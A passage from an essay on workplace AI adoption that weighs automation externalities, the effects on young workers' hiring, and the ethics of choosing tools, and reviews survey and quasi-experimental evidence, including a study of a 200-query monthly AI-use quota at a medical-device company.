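The firms share the sector's sales equally, so a firm that automates one more task bears only ℓ/N of the loss. It keeps automating until α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms could jointly maximise their profits, they would stop at α = (s − ℓ)/k. (Both formulas apply when the answer lies between 0 and 1.)

Suppose that a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, that workers spend half their income in the sector, and that 30 per cent of lost income is replaced. These proportions come from an illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Automating a task saves a firm $70 and costs the sector $35 in sales, but with seven firms, the firm that automates loses only $5 of those sales. If k is $100, each firm automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although 35 per cent would be best for all of them. Compared with no automation, profit rises by less than $2 per task, instead of the roughly $6 possible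 at 35 per cent.

The result is worse if AI saves little and is easy to install everywhere. If AI costs $80 a task and k is zero, a firm saves $20 on each task it automates and loses only $5 in sales, so it automates everything. Its six rivals do the same, and their layoffs cost it another $30. Each firm ends up $15 per task worse off than if all seven had kept their staff, and the staff have lost their jobs. A firm that held back would still lose the $30 and would miss out on its own savings.

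This is a problem for the view that workers' shared control matters most. Suppose the workers at one firm negotiate good severance pay and then vote for automation. The severance pay reduces the loss of sales by letting people who receive it keep buying things, but most of the remaining loss falls on other firms, whose workers had no vote. A basic income would support those who lose their jobs, but it would not change how much a firm saves by replacing them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that, of the policies they examine, only a tax on each automated task would fully correct the problem. In these two examples the tax would be $30, the loss that each firm imposes on its rivals.

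The conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. The model covers one sector and one period, and its basic version assumes that wages are fixed and owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If wages can fall or owners spend more there, the excess automation usually shrinks but does not disappear. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, η would be above 1 and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think their simplifications make the problem look smaller than it is, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. But a one-sector model also leaves out jobs that appear elsewhere when owners and customers spend their savings there. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the model identifies a weakness in the economy, and they do not claim that it describes a crisis already under way.

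### Applicants who could not refuse

People looking for their first job may be among the outsiders most affected by AI use in workplaces. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They found no widespread job losses. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

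This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The falls were also largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the fall in young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to it. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. In one comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference shrank to 9 points after the researchers adjusted for how many people in each occupation had been to college. With further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant.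 The adjustment for college may remove a rival explanation, but it may also remove part of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.

Other evidence is mixed. Iscenko and Millet (2026) dispute that AI explains the gap reported in an earlier version of the study. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. The study's finding and this one could both be true, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café is not unemployed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) describes a larger fall in permanent hiring of young people in occupations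 exposed to AI, but no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

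The evidence fits a slowdown in hiring for certain jobs better than a general loss of work, and nobody knows how much of that slowdown AI has caused. Even a small effect would matter to the argument, because it would harm people who never had a tool to accept or refuse. Suppose all ten accountants at a firm volunteer to use AI, and the firm then stops hiring its usual two trainees a year. Everyone who uses the software chose it, but two people outside the firm miss out on jobs each year. They may never learn why the firm isn't hiring, and nobody can say which applicants would have got the jobs.

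The applicants had no right to be hired, so on the contract view nobody has wronged them. Someone who judges by consequences can count their loss anyway, but must also count the gains to the shopkeeper who can now afford an accountant and to anyone who finds work because AI made a new business possible.

### Sharing the gains

Suppose a company requires five assistants to use software that saves each of them eight hours of a forty-hour week. Together they save forty hours, or one full-time job. The company could give all five a four-day week at full pay, or it could dismiss one of them and keep the money. The tool and the mandate are the same either way, but the assistants would have little reason to resent the mandate if they got the shorter week, and a great deal of reason if one of them were dismissed.

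There is a good argument that the company should share its gains. When a city demolishes a house to build a road, it pays the owner, because one person should not have to bear the loss for everyone else's benefit. The assistants likewise have to change how they work so that the company can save money. But a new bakery that takes half its neighbour's customers owes the neighbour nothing. If everyone who found a cheaper method had to compensate every rival, few useful inventions would spread.

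Each comparison seems right for a different case. The company has directed its assistants' work and profits from the change, so it is in a good position to share the savings with them. Ines does not owe Tomas $40, since she only competed with him and may soon be as badly off as he is. If his losses call for a remedy, taxes could pay for retraining or income support, which would spread the cost among the people who benefit from cheaper translation.

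The gains may not reach customers in any case. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 firms surveyed by the Banque de France in early 2026 expected AI to raise productivity more over the next three years than it had so far. The firms also expected it to reduce employment moderately, but they did not expect their prices to fall significantly. If the firms are right, they could keep much of the benefit. Workers care about their own share of that benefit. Hale (2026), in *Workers don't mind if AI is making their employer more productive*, reports that they are generally willing to use AI as long as they are paid well.

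In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, sharing profits with workers reduces excessive automation but usually cannot eliminate it by itself. No firm would do so voluntarily, because a firm that gives its workers a dollar gets back only a small part of what they spend, and its rivals get most of the rest.

Money also can't replace everything that makes work meaningful. A translator who now corrects a machine's sentences may miss the skilled part of her job even if she still earns $100 a day. Some people would gladly accept that loss for a shorter week, and others would not.

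### When someone else would choose better

Suppose a manager knows which tool would be best for an employee and orders her to use it. Her work improves, but she may still feel that the decision was hers to make. This is the main objection to judging tools by their consequences. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a way to assess it by giving three reasons why people value having a choice.

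One reason is *instrumental*. A diner who orders from a menu will usually like her meal better than if the waiter had picked it. How far this applies to an AI tool depends on what the worker knows. She may judge well whether it saves time but poorly whether it will erode her skills over five years. But other people can also misjudge what she needs. Ranjit and colleagues found that developers emphasised politeness, strictness and imagination in AI systems, while workers preferred systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical. Most employers also choose tools to benefit the business, so managers probably rarely overrule employees purely for the employees' own good.

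A choice can have what Scanlon calls *representative* value even when someone else would choose better. A man may want to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even if a shop assistant would pick something she would like more, because the present is supposed to come from him. A teacher might feel the same about her comments on a pupil's essay. If her school requires her to send comments written by AI, she loses something even if they are more helpful than her own. An office worker who must let AI fill in her expense forms has no such complaint.

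Choice has *symbolic* value when denying it to someone implies that she is less competent than others. For example, a company might let its engineers decide whether to use an AI assistant but require its support staff to use it. The support staff could reasonably feel insulted even if the assistant is excellent.

Someone who judges by consequences could count feelings of insult and the loss of personal expression among the bad effects, but would let enough small benefits outweigh them. Scanlon asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action, and he compares different individuals' reasons for and against it rather than adding up benefits. If the $115 that clients save on Ines and Tomas's work is spread across 1,150 of them, each saves 10 cents, while Tomas loses $15. For Scanlon, the number of clients does not by itself make their savings more important than his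 loss.

This still does not give Tomas a right to stop Ines. A principle that let him do so would let any worker block a cheaper way of doing the same job, and many people would stand to lose much more than 10 cents. Nor does it always give a worker the right to refuse a tool. Scanlon explains why a worker's choice has value, but that value can be small. If a hospital requires its nurses to use software that catches fatal overdoses, a patient has a much stronger reason to want that requirement than a nurse has to want a choice.

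His account also helps with people who had no choice. He imagines officials who have to move hazardous waste near a town. They put up fences and warn the residents, giving them a good chance of staying safe. Someone who then goes in out of curiosity has a weaker complaint than someone the officials never tried to warn. The subscriber can stop using her chatbot if she notices her skills fading, but a trainee the accountants' firm never hired had no such chance to protect herself. That is a reason to help her in another way, such as by paying firms to train beginners.

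### Where the view is most convincing

The view gives the *banned-tool worker* stronger support than any other so far. Her chatbot saves her time, so her employer needs to show that the ban prevents a greater harm and that a secure version of the tool would not prevent the same harm. If her colleagues complain about long machine-written messages, her employer can ask her to keep hers short.

This view also implies that the *quota worker's* mandate is wrong, at least in part. If she makes 60 of her 200 monthly queries only to reach the target, those queries waste her time and benefit nobody. Whether mandates improve work in other ways is an empirical question, but a company could encourage useful queries without fining people who skip useless ones.

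The view leaves out how managers treat workers, as the case of the *call-centre worker* shows. The scoring software may help her supervisor train her, so that she gets better at the job and enjoys it more. Judged by these results, the software is a success. But if her managers would never let a program score their own calls, she can still object to how they treat her.

Ines, the translator, does nothing wrong by adopting the software. If she had refused it after Tomas adopted it, she would have earned $60 instead of $85, and he would have earned $130. Her refusal would have benefited Tomas and kept prices higher for clients. It makes little sense to hold her responsible for a loss she could not have prevented alone, even though she chose the tool herself.

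Similarly, the accountant who bought her own chatbot did not wrong the trainees by working faster, because hiring was her employer's decision. But her employer cannot answer concerns about the trainees by saying that she was happy to use the chatbot, because her consent covers only what happens to her.

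## How AI tools are adopted at work in practice

If workers chose a tool themselves, their employer has a good reply to many of the complaints discussed so far. People disagree about how often this happens. Some say workers took up chatbots because they found them useful, often before their employers had a policy, and that only a few have had AI imposed on them. Others say most workers now use AI under a manager who decides their pay and has made clear that they should use it, so we can infer little from their use about what they want.

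### How many workers use AI

In August 2026, Gallup found that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent every day. Daily use was 44 per cent in technology and 29 per cent in finance, but between 8 and 17 per cent in most other industries. Gallup recruits respondents at random and weights their answers to match the population, so these are probably the best current figures for the United States.

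Workers could start much of this use on their own. Gallup found that 51 per cent of the AI users it surveyed in the second quarter of 2026 used AI for writing and editing and 49 per cent for search or research, compared with 16 per cent for help with coding. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, though most notice no change in mental effort. A worker who can save an hour a day on emails has reason to use a chatbot even if her boss doesn't tell her to.

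Companies that sell workplace software publish much higher figures. Glean, which sells an AI platform, puts AI use at 87 per cent of "digital workers". A poll for Hubstaff, which makes time-tracking software, put it at 79 per cent in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026). All 1,068 Hubstaff respondents had full-time, computer-based jobs, so the figure may be accurate for them but does not cover workers such as nurses or bus drivers. A sponsor's commercial interest does not always lead to a higher figure. In a poll that Google commissioned from Ipsos (2026), three in five American employees were not using AI.

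Estimates of adoption also depend on how the survey question is worded. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in May and June 2025. About 52 per cent had used generative AI for work at some time, but only 37 per cent had done so in the previous week. An adoption figure based on any past use would include a clerk who tried a chatbot once and disliked it.

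### Workers with a say at work use AI more

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) examines who took up AI early, using face-to-face interviews from 2024 with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Interviewers asked whether they used AI at work to simplify "complex mental tasks" or make recommendations, with ChatGPT as one of the examples. Twelve per cent said yes, with national shares ranging from under 3 per cent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Those levels are now out of date, but the findings about which kinds of workers used AI are still useful.

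Henseke scored each occupation's exposure to AI by how many of its jobs consist largely of tasks that language models could speed up. AI use rose with exposure, from 1.5 per cent of workers in the least exposed fifth to nearly a quarter in the most exposed. Many people in highly exposed occupations did not use AI, so Henseke examined how employees who used it differed from others in the same occupation.

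When each feature of a job was considered separately, the link between exposure and use was stronger for employees who could decide the order, method and speed of their tasks, and for those who had received training in the past year. It was also stronger in workplaces with more than 100 people, and among employees whom managers consulted about objectives and who could influence decisions that affected their work.

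When Henseke put all these workplace features into one model, together with sex, education and the kind of task, only employees' influence still made a clear difference. A rise of one standard deviation in influence added 1.6 percentage points to the effect of the same rise in exposure. For control over one's own tasks, the figure fell from 1.7 points to 0.4, which could easily be due to chance. Henseke suggests that people with this control also tend to have influence and do more demanding work, so control explains little more once the model includes those. The link with training was clearer in comparisons between countries. Exposed workers were more ready to use AI in countries where more of the workforce received training, even after Henseke allowed for how many people worked at computers.

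The keenest users were the people with the most say at work, which one would not expect if orders had been driving adoption. This gives some support to the view that early use was mostly free. But influence at work often comes with seniority and a sympathetic boss, and the survey took place before many employers had begun to press workers to use AI. Henseke also notes that a study by Bick and colleagues found employers' encouragement to be the main reason Americans use AI more than Europeans. Both findings could be right, since encouragement might explain differences between countries while having a say helps explain which of two colleagues in the same occupation takes up the tool.

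### What an employer's encouragement adds

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) offers the best comparison of workers with and without employer encouragement. It reports a late 2024 survey of some 25,000 people in Denmark in eleven occupations well suited to chatbots, including accountants, journalists and teachers. Where employers did not encourage chatbot use, supply a chatbot or offer training, about 41 per cent of workers had used one at work and 7 per cent did so daily. Among similar workers, the figures were 76 and 18 per cent where employers only encouraged use, and 93 and 28 per cent where they did all three.

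If employers caused all of these differences, then 41 of every 76 people who had tried a chatbot in the workplaces that only encouraged it would have tried one anyway. On the same assumption, only 7 of every 28 daily users in the workplaces that did all three would have been daily users without their employer's efforts. Workers therefore seem to try chatbots largely on their own initiative, but daily use seems to depend much more on their employers.

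Employers' encouragement may not have caused all of the difference in chatbot use, since a manager might encourage chatbots because half her team already likes them. Humlum and Vestergaard treat their comparison as descriptive, but the pattern held among firms of similar age, size and productivity and among workers with similar tasks. Such features of a firm explained only 1.3 per cent of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. Two accountants in very similar firms could therefore easily have worked under different policies, which makes comparing them fairer.

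Humlum and Vestergaard add that encouragement will tend to bring in people who gain less from the tool. A journalist who finds a chatbot very helpful probably uses it without being asked, so her editor's encouragement mostly affects colleagues who expected less from it. An employer's most enthusiastic workers are therefore weak evidence that everyone likes the tool, because they needed the least persuading to use it.

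More recent Danish figures suggest that managers strongly influence whether employees use AI. In Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026), two in three employees whose manager actively encouraged AI used it every day, while three in five of those without such encouragement never used it. The earlier survey covered only exposed occupations and the newer one covers the workforce in general, so together they cannot show a trend. Gallup's *AI in the Workplace* found a similar pattern in the United States in February 2026. Among employees whose organisations made AI available, 78 per cent of those who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI used it at least a few times a week, compared with 44 per cent of the rest.

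Encouragement can leave employees free to choose, and a manager who shows a nervous employee how to use a program may give her an option she did not really have before. But encouragement can also be an order that nobody wants to put in writing. When Lin's manager told the team that the assistant was optional but that he would be interested to see who used it, a survey would have counted this as encouragement. Many Danish employees, however, seem to be neglected more than pressured. In Ipsos's study, half had no clear expectations about how to use AI, and only a quarter had been offered any training. More than half were never invited to take part in decisions about it, rising to three in four among women aged 49 to 66.

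### Pressure from above

Some employers have done much more than encourage AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard mention that Shopify, a Canadian company that makes software for online shops, publicly changed AI use from optional to expected for its staff in 2025. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the consulting firm Accenture had linked AI use to promotion. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* traces the story to a leaked memo to senior staff.

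The same article describes a dispute about Meta. The news site The Information had reported that Meta's new performance review system would track developers' use of AI and evaluate them on it. A Meta spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, replied that the company bases reviews on the "impact generated by these tools" and not on how much people use them. That standard would spare developers from running pointless queries, but it might still penalise those who work without AI. A developer could do well by any method if reviewers looked only at what she achieved, but if they looked for impact that came from AI, even excellent unaided work would not count on that measure.

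According to *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026), the cybersecurity company Mimecast was also grading its employees on their use of AI by December 2026, but it gave them no credit for saving time. A worker there who uses AI only to finish her reports earlier will not improve her review.

Chinese companies have set some of the most exact targets. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), an article on the use of AI in performance reviews, describes targets much stricter than the quota of 200 queries a month that Gong and colleagues studied. Luo Fuli, who leads work on large models at the phone maker Xiaomi, said publicly that team members who had fewer than 100 conversations with AI a day could resign. An internet company in Shenzhen wants AI to generate more than 80 per cent of its programmers' code and gives those who fall short a worse quarterly rating.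 Its programmers regularly post screenshots in a staff chat group to complain that their AI-written code has been counted as human-written.

Huxiu also describes pressure on people whose output is harder to count. DingTalk, which makes office software, forbids its staff to write documents or take notes themselves. Designers at another company must use AI to make more than 40 per cent of their images each month. They may have to generate dozens of versions to get a usable one, and their workload has doubled. Some employees elsewhere pass off proposals they wrote themselves as AI's work, because otherwise nobody will approve them.

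Journalists chose these cases because they are striking. They show that strict mandates exist at large, well-known companies, but they don show how many workers are subject to one. A September 2025 survey by the company AI Resume Builder, reported by IT Brew, doesn't show this either. It found that 58 per cent of 1,295 companies required "a certain number" of employees to use AI. A firm of 1,000 people that requires it of twenty engineers would count the same in that survey as a firm that requires it of everyone. If all the companies with mandates were like the first firm, the mandates would cover about 1 per cent of workers across the surveyed companies.

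Pressure also falls unevenly. SHRM's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), from an American association for human resources staff, finds that entry-level and early-career workers feel the most pressure to use AI, with 45 per cent reporting it. The leaked Accenture memo went to senior people, many of whom could presumably pass up a promotion and live well. Such a person uses the tool voluntarily by Olsaretti's definition, even if she resents it. A trainee with rent to pay and nothing yet on her CV would find even a much vaguer hint harder to ignore.

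Employers may insist on AI tools partly because executives have a different experience of them from their staff. The consulting firm Section surveyed 5,000 white-collar workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, summarised in Briefly's *How much does AI improve work efficiency?*, more than 40 per cent of top executives said that AI saved them over eight hours a week. Two-thirds of employees who did not manage anyone said it saved them less than two hours, or none. Section advises companies on AI, so it has an interest in the results, but Gallup's February survey similarly found that leaders used AI more often than staff who managed nobody. An executive who saves a day a week may sincerely believe that her staff will welcome being told to use AI. Joshua Brown, a security chief whom IT Brew interviewed, suggests two less flattering motives,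 fear of missing out and a wish to get value from expensive licences.

Cost has also led some employers to put less pressure on staff to use AI. *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, July 2026) reported that incentives were changing as AI bills arrived. Workers may welcome this, but it does not give them a say, and the pressure could return if costs fell.

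### Bans, permission and secrecy

In the Danish survey, about 43 per cent of employers encouraged the use of chatbots, another 21 per cent explicitly allowed it, and only 6 per cent prohibited it. Many employers had restricted ChatGPT when it first appeared because they worried about confidential data and wrong answers. The remaining bans were mostly in occupations where those worries are greatest, such as financial advice and law. The recruiting boss mentioned earlier had a newer complaint, that he was tired of reading AI-written messages.

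Workers use AI a great deal without their employer's involvement, but they may be breaking a rule much less often. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) surveyed public employees in four regions of the world, and in every region more of them used AI than worked for an organisation that had adopted it. The gap was widest in education in the European Union, where 86 per cent used AI and 22 per cent said their organisation had adopted it. At least 64 per cent therefore used AI without reporting that their organisation had adopted it. A teacher in that group who plans lessons with her own chatbot may have the head's approval, or the school may never have considered the matter.

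The same subtraction gives a minimum for the United States. In Gallup's August figures, 53 per cent of employees use AI at least occasionally and 49 per cent say their organisation has introduced it. Even if everyone in the second group used AI, 4 per cent of employees would be using it at organisations that, to their knowledge, had not introduced it. The real share must be higher, because many people with access to AI at work do not use it.

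Estimates of unsanctioned use in the strict sense vary widely, mostly because surveys count different things. HRTech Cube's *Sonara Survey* reports a poll for Sonara, which sells an AI job-search service. Thirty per cent of workers said their employer did not allow AI, and 5 per cent of those used it anyway without the employer's knowledge. That is 1.5 per cent of all workers, which is probably too low, since people who hide their AI use from an employer may not admit it to a pollster. A 2024 report by Microsoft and LinkedIn gives a much higher figure of about 78 per cent, but this is the share of workers already using AI who brought their own tools to work. It would include a worker whose manager had recommended the tool.

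Hiding AI use differs from using it without permission, since workers may hide a tool that their employer allows. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who used generative AI for work at least once a week. Earlier research had explained concealment by shame or a wish for status. The interviews suggested pride as a further motive, because people felt that only someone who knew the subject well could remove the signs of AI from a text. This secrecy kept colleagues from learning each other's methods. The sample is too small to show how common this is, and the study excluded anyone whose employer banned AI.

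Workers also have a more practical reason to keep quiet about using AI. In the experiments that Tangermann reported, supervisors were much less likely to trust employees who had used it. Xia and colleagues cite other research in which people who disclosed their AI use seemed less credible and their work seemed worse. Supervisors in an experiment have no history with the employee, and one who has worked with her for years may care much more about whether her reports are usually right. Still, the penalty makes it hard to treat AI as an ordinary tool that workers are free to use or not. If a worker's company promotes people for using AI but her manager distrusts those who do, she can be penalized whether or not she uses it.

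Workers may also keep quiet about using AI because of what they do with the time it saves. Suh and Oh found almost no connection between how much time Korean users saved and how much more they produced, and concluded that the users mainly took the time as leisure during the working day. But in Denmark, 85 per cent of users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks. Humlum and Vestergaard asked users directly whether they were resting, which people may not like to admit, while Suh and Oh inferred it from separate answers about hours and output. If the Korean result is nearer the truth, many workers have equally good reasons to choose AI and to keep quiet about it, as Eve did with her spreadsheet program.

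Some workers pass off AI output as their own, while the Chinese employees whose proposals were rejected disguise their work as AI output. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) describes research in which people exaggerated their AI skills because they feared for their jobs. An employer who relies on what staff say could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much they use AI. Mandates can even lead to unsanctioned use. Brown warns that employees who need a good review but find the approved tool too awkward will turn to one the company has not approved.

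### Workers who do not use it

In the February 2026 survey, Gallup asked non-users whose organisation made AI available why they did not use it. Forty-six per cent preferred to keep working as they did, 43 per cent worried about privacy, security or compliance, 43 per cent were ethically opposed to using AI, and 39 per cent did not believe it could help with their work. Many gave more than one reason. Occasional users had similar worries about data, but only 25 per cent had ethical objections and 22 per cent doubted that AI could help.

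In an earlier Gallup poll, only 16 per cent of non-users said lack of access was their main reason for not using AI. Most of the others could have used it but chose not to, or thought it irrelevant to their job, as it may well be in roofing, for example.

Many workers can leave an available AI tool unused, which is the best evidence that much workplace AI is still optional. It also suggests that not every refusal comes from ignorance or a lack of training, since someone with an ethical objection may understand the tool perfectly well. But a survey of current employees leaves out anyone who resigned or was dismissed over AI, and people can refuse for a while without penalty and then be passed over at the next round of promotions.

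Workers who decline to use AI can still be affected by other people's decision to use it. Four per cent of the Danish workers who had never used a chatbot said that chatbots had created new work for them. Among teachers in this group, the figure was 10 per cent, largely because they now had to monitor and respond to their students' use of AI.

Some workers comply outwardly and resist in other ways. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI agents, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence, in which 29 per cent of employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. "Sabotage" is a strong word, and Writer has a commercial interest in presenting staff as an obstacle to introducing AI. Huxiu quotes a milder example, an employee who deliberately leaves AI's mistakes uncorrected for fear that it will learn the job. Any of these surveys would count this employee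 as a user, along with someone who resented every query, but neither should be counted as having accepted AI.

### How much use is chosen

Most people who have tried AI at work, or who use it now and then, probably did so because they wanted to. Among Danish workers whose employers had done nothing to promote chatbots, around four in ten had tried one anyway, and public employees in four regions were ahead of their organisations in adopting AI. Daily use, however, is much more common where managers push for it. Some of those daily users are grateful for the push and others are afraid to ignore it, but the figures do not show how many are in each group.

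Nobody has a sound estimate of how many workers must use AI or face a penalty. The named companies employ many people, but their rules often cover only certain jobs, and the one large survey of mandates counted companies, not workers. Required use is clearly not negligible, but there is no good evidence that it is yet the norm for people who use AI at work.

Better surveys could narrow this down, but they would need questions about more than frequency and encouragement. Marta and Lin would give identical answers to Gallup's questions, since both use the assistant every day and have a manager who supports it. To tell them apart, an interviewer would have to ask what would happen if they stopped using it, and how long each could manage without the job. The interviewer would also need to ask whether they would keep using the assistant if nobody tracked their use, because a worker under a strict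 mandate may like the tool and use it for her own reasons.

The call-centre worker would hardly appear in the figures. Henseke points out that the European survey picks up only AI that workers notice themselves using, so it leaves out systems that run in the background. She could truthfully say that she doesn't use AI at work even if a program scored every call she took.

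## Whether being required to use AI changes its effects

Requiring workers to use an AI tool might change how well they use it. Suppose two accountants have the same program for checking invoices. One asked for it, tries it on odd cases and learns where it fails. The other has to run every invoice through it, so she clicks "accept" each time and carries on checking by hand. If workers usually react to orders as the second accountant does, even people who care only about consequences, and may otherwise not much mind whether workers chose a helpful tool, have a reason to let them choose.

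It is hard to tell whether requiring people to use AI changes its effects, because people who choose a tool differ from those who do not. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial in which the Chinese company Alibaba gave some customer-service agents an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Of those with access, 17.9 per cent never used it and 6.2 per cent used it in every chat. Newer agents and those whom customers had rated lower before the trial tended to use it more. A manager who compared users with non-users might conclude that the assistant made people worse at their jobs, even if it had helped them.

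This problem, called *selection bias*, can also make a tool look more effective than it is. If the most skilled people in an office take up AI first, they will outperform their colleagues, but they would have done so without it. Their manager may then require everyone to use AI and not understand why the others don't catch up.

Researchers can avoid the bias by handing out access at random, as the Alibaba trial did. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), firms did the same with licences for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Comparing everyone who got access with everyone who did not gives the effect of the offer. Dividing that by the share who took it up gives the average effect on users, provided access does nothing for people who ignore it. If agents with access finish 4 more chats a week on average and 80 per cent of them use the assistant, users gain an average of 4 / 0.8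 = 5 chats. But a mandate would mainly change what the other 20 per cent do, and the trial cannot show what they would gain. Some of them may have ignored the assistant because it did not suit their work.

Another method is to compare each worker's output before and after she starts using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) does this with developers' monthly output at a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. The study compares the change in each developer's output with that of colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This controls for any lasting differences between keen and reluctant developers, but it cannot isolate the effect of the mandate because the target applied to the whole company.

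### A quota of 200 queries a month

The most detailed evidence about a mandate comes from Gong and colleagues, who studied the medical-device company on which the quota worker is modelled. On 1 March 2025 the company gave staff outside production access to an AI assistant that could search technical documents, customer records and regulations. With it, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60. Only 14.8 per cent of staff tried it in the first month. On 31 March the chief executive's office imposed the 200-query quota, with its warning and fine, on about 5,000 employees.

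By the end of April, 46 per cent of staff had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June 59.1 per cent had. The mandate probably caused much of this rise, but the assistant was only a month old when the mandate began, and some people would have tried it eventually anyway. Many of the roughly four in ten employees who had still not used it after three months presumably either accepted the risk of a fine or did not expect to pay one.

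Employees who did use the assistant rarely did much more than the rule required. Of their monthly totals, 12 per cent were exactly 200 and 95 per cent were 220 or lower. They also used it more towards the end of the month. Each of the last working days accounted for 7 to 8 per cent of the month's queries, compared with about 3 per cent for each day in the first half.

Gong and colleagues, who had the full text of every query, found that 31 per cent either repeated, word for word, something the same employee had already asked that month or had nothing to do with work. They used a language model to classify queries by relevance to work, and its labels agreed well with those of three people who labelled a sample of 1,000. The figure may understate the waste, because an employee can also pad her total with sensible questions about work and never read the answers.

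Workers will inflate their recorded AI use even without the threat of a fine. Amazon recently scrapped an internal leaderboard of AI use because employees were gaming it, according to Fortune (2026). This practice is known as "tokenmaxxing", after the tokens, or fragments of text, that AI systems process. A leaderboard does not require anyone to use AI, so some of the damage that people attribute to mandates may come from counting how often workers use it. An employer can also require a tool without counting its use, for example by moving all case notes into one AI system, and staff then have no total to inflate.

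### What happened when the company halved the quota

Branches reported that staff found 200 queries a month too time-consuming, and in July 2025 headquarters lowered the quota to 100. It announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, and some branches took the memo for a guideline and waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 adopted the lower quota in July, eight adopted it later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old one in December. The researchers could therefore compare employees who faced different quotas in the same month.

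They used a difference-in-differences method. Suppose use falls from 110 queries a month to 80 in a branch that switches, and from 100 to 99 in a branch that does not. The second branch suggests that one query would have disappeared anyway, so the lower quota removed 30 − 1 = 29. Gong and colleagues made this comparison for all the branches together by estimating

queries = employee's usual level + effect of the month + β × lower quota + chance variation,

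where "lower quota" is 1 if the employee's branch has switched and 0 if it has not. The number β is the effect of switching. The method assumes that, without the switch, use would have changed in the same way in both groups of branches. Their use had moved in parallel beforehand, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it would switch, which makes the assumption reasonable.

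| Monthly result per employee | Effect of the lower quota | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | 28.7 fewer | 16.9 to 42.9 fewer |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 26.0 fewer | 19.0 to 33.1 fewer |
| Other work-related queries | 2.7 fewer | 14.2 fewer to 7.5 more |
| Sales (sales staff only) | 7% higher | 1% to 15% higher |

Repeated and off-task queries therefore made up about 90 per cent of the fall. The change in useful queries was small and could easily be due to chance, though the study cannot rule out a loss of up to 14 a month. The queries most relevant to people's jobs increased by 11.5 a month.

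Some employees had tried the assistant before anyone told them to. When the quota fell, these early users cut about 38 repeated or off-task queries a month, while other employees cut about 23. So the quota had led even willing users to pad their totals. The early users also cut about 15 work-related queries, and nobody knows how many of those had been useful.

The rise in sales is the most surprising and least certain result. It comes from some 500 salespeople in eight branches. Saved time can hardly explain it, because at two minutes each, 28 pointless queries would take less than an hour a month. Salespeople did tend to sell more in months when they made fewer such queries, but that relationship would predict a rise of less than 1 per cent. Gong and colleagues suggest that the end-of-month rush to meet the quota may have interfered with selling, or that staff put the assistant to better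 use. Morale may also have improved, or the true effect may be nearer the bottom of the range.

The study gives good evidence that a quota of 100 queries was better than a quota of 200, but it does not compare a mandate with free choice, because all the branches began with the 200-query mandate on the same day. A manager who favours mandates can point to the thousands of people who tried the assistant only after the order. A critic can reply that under the lower quota, 11 per cent of active users' monthly totals were exactly 100, and 18 per cent of queries were still repeated or off-task.

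### Why an order might spoil a useful tool

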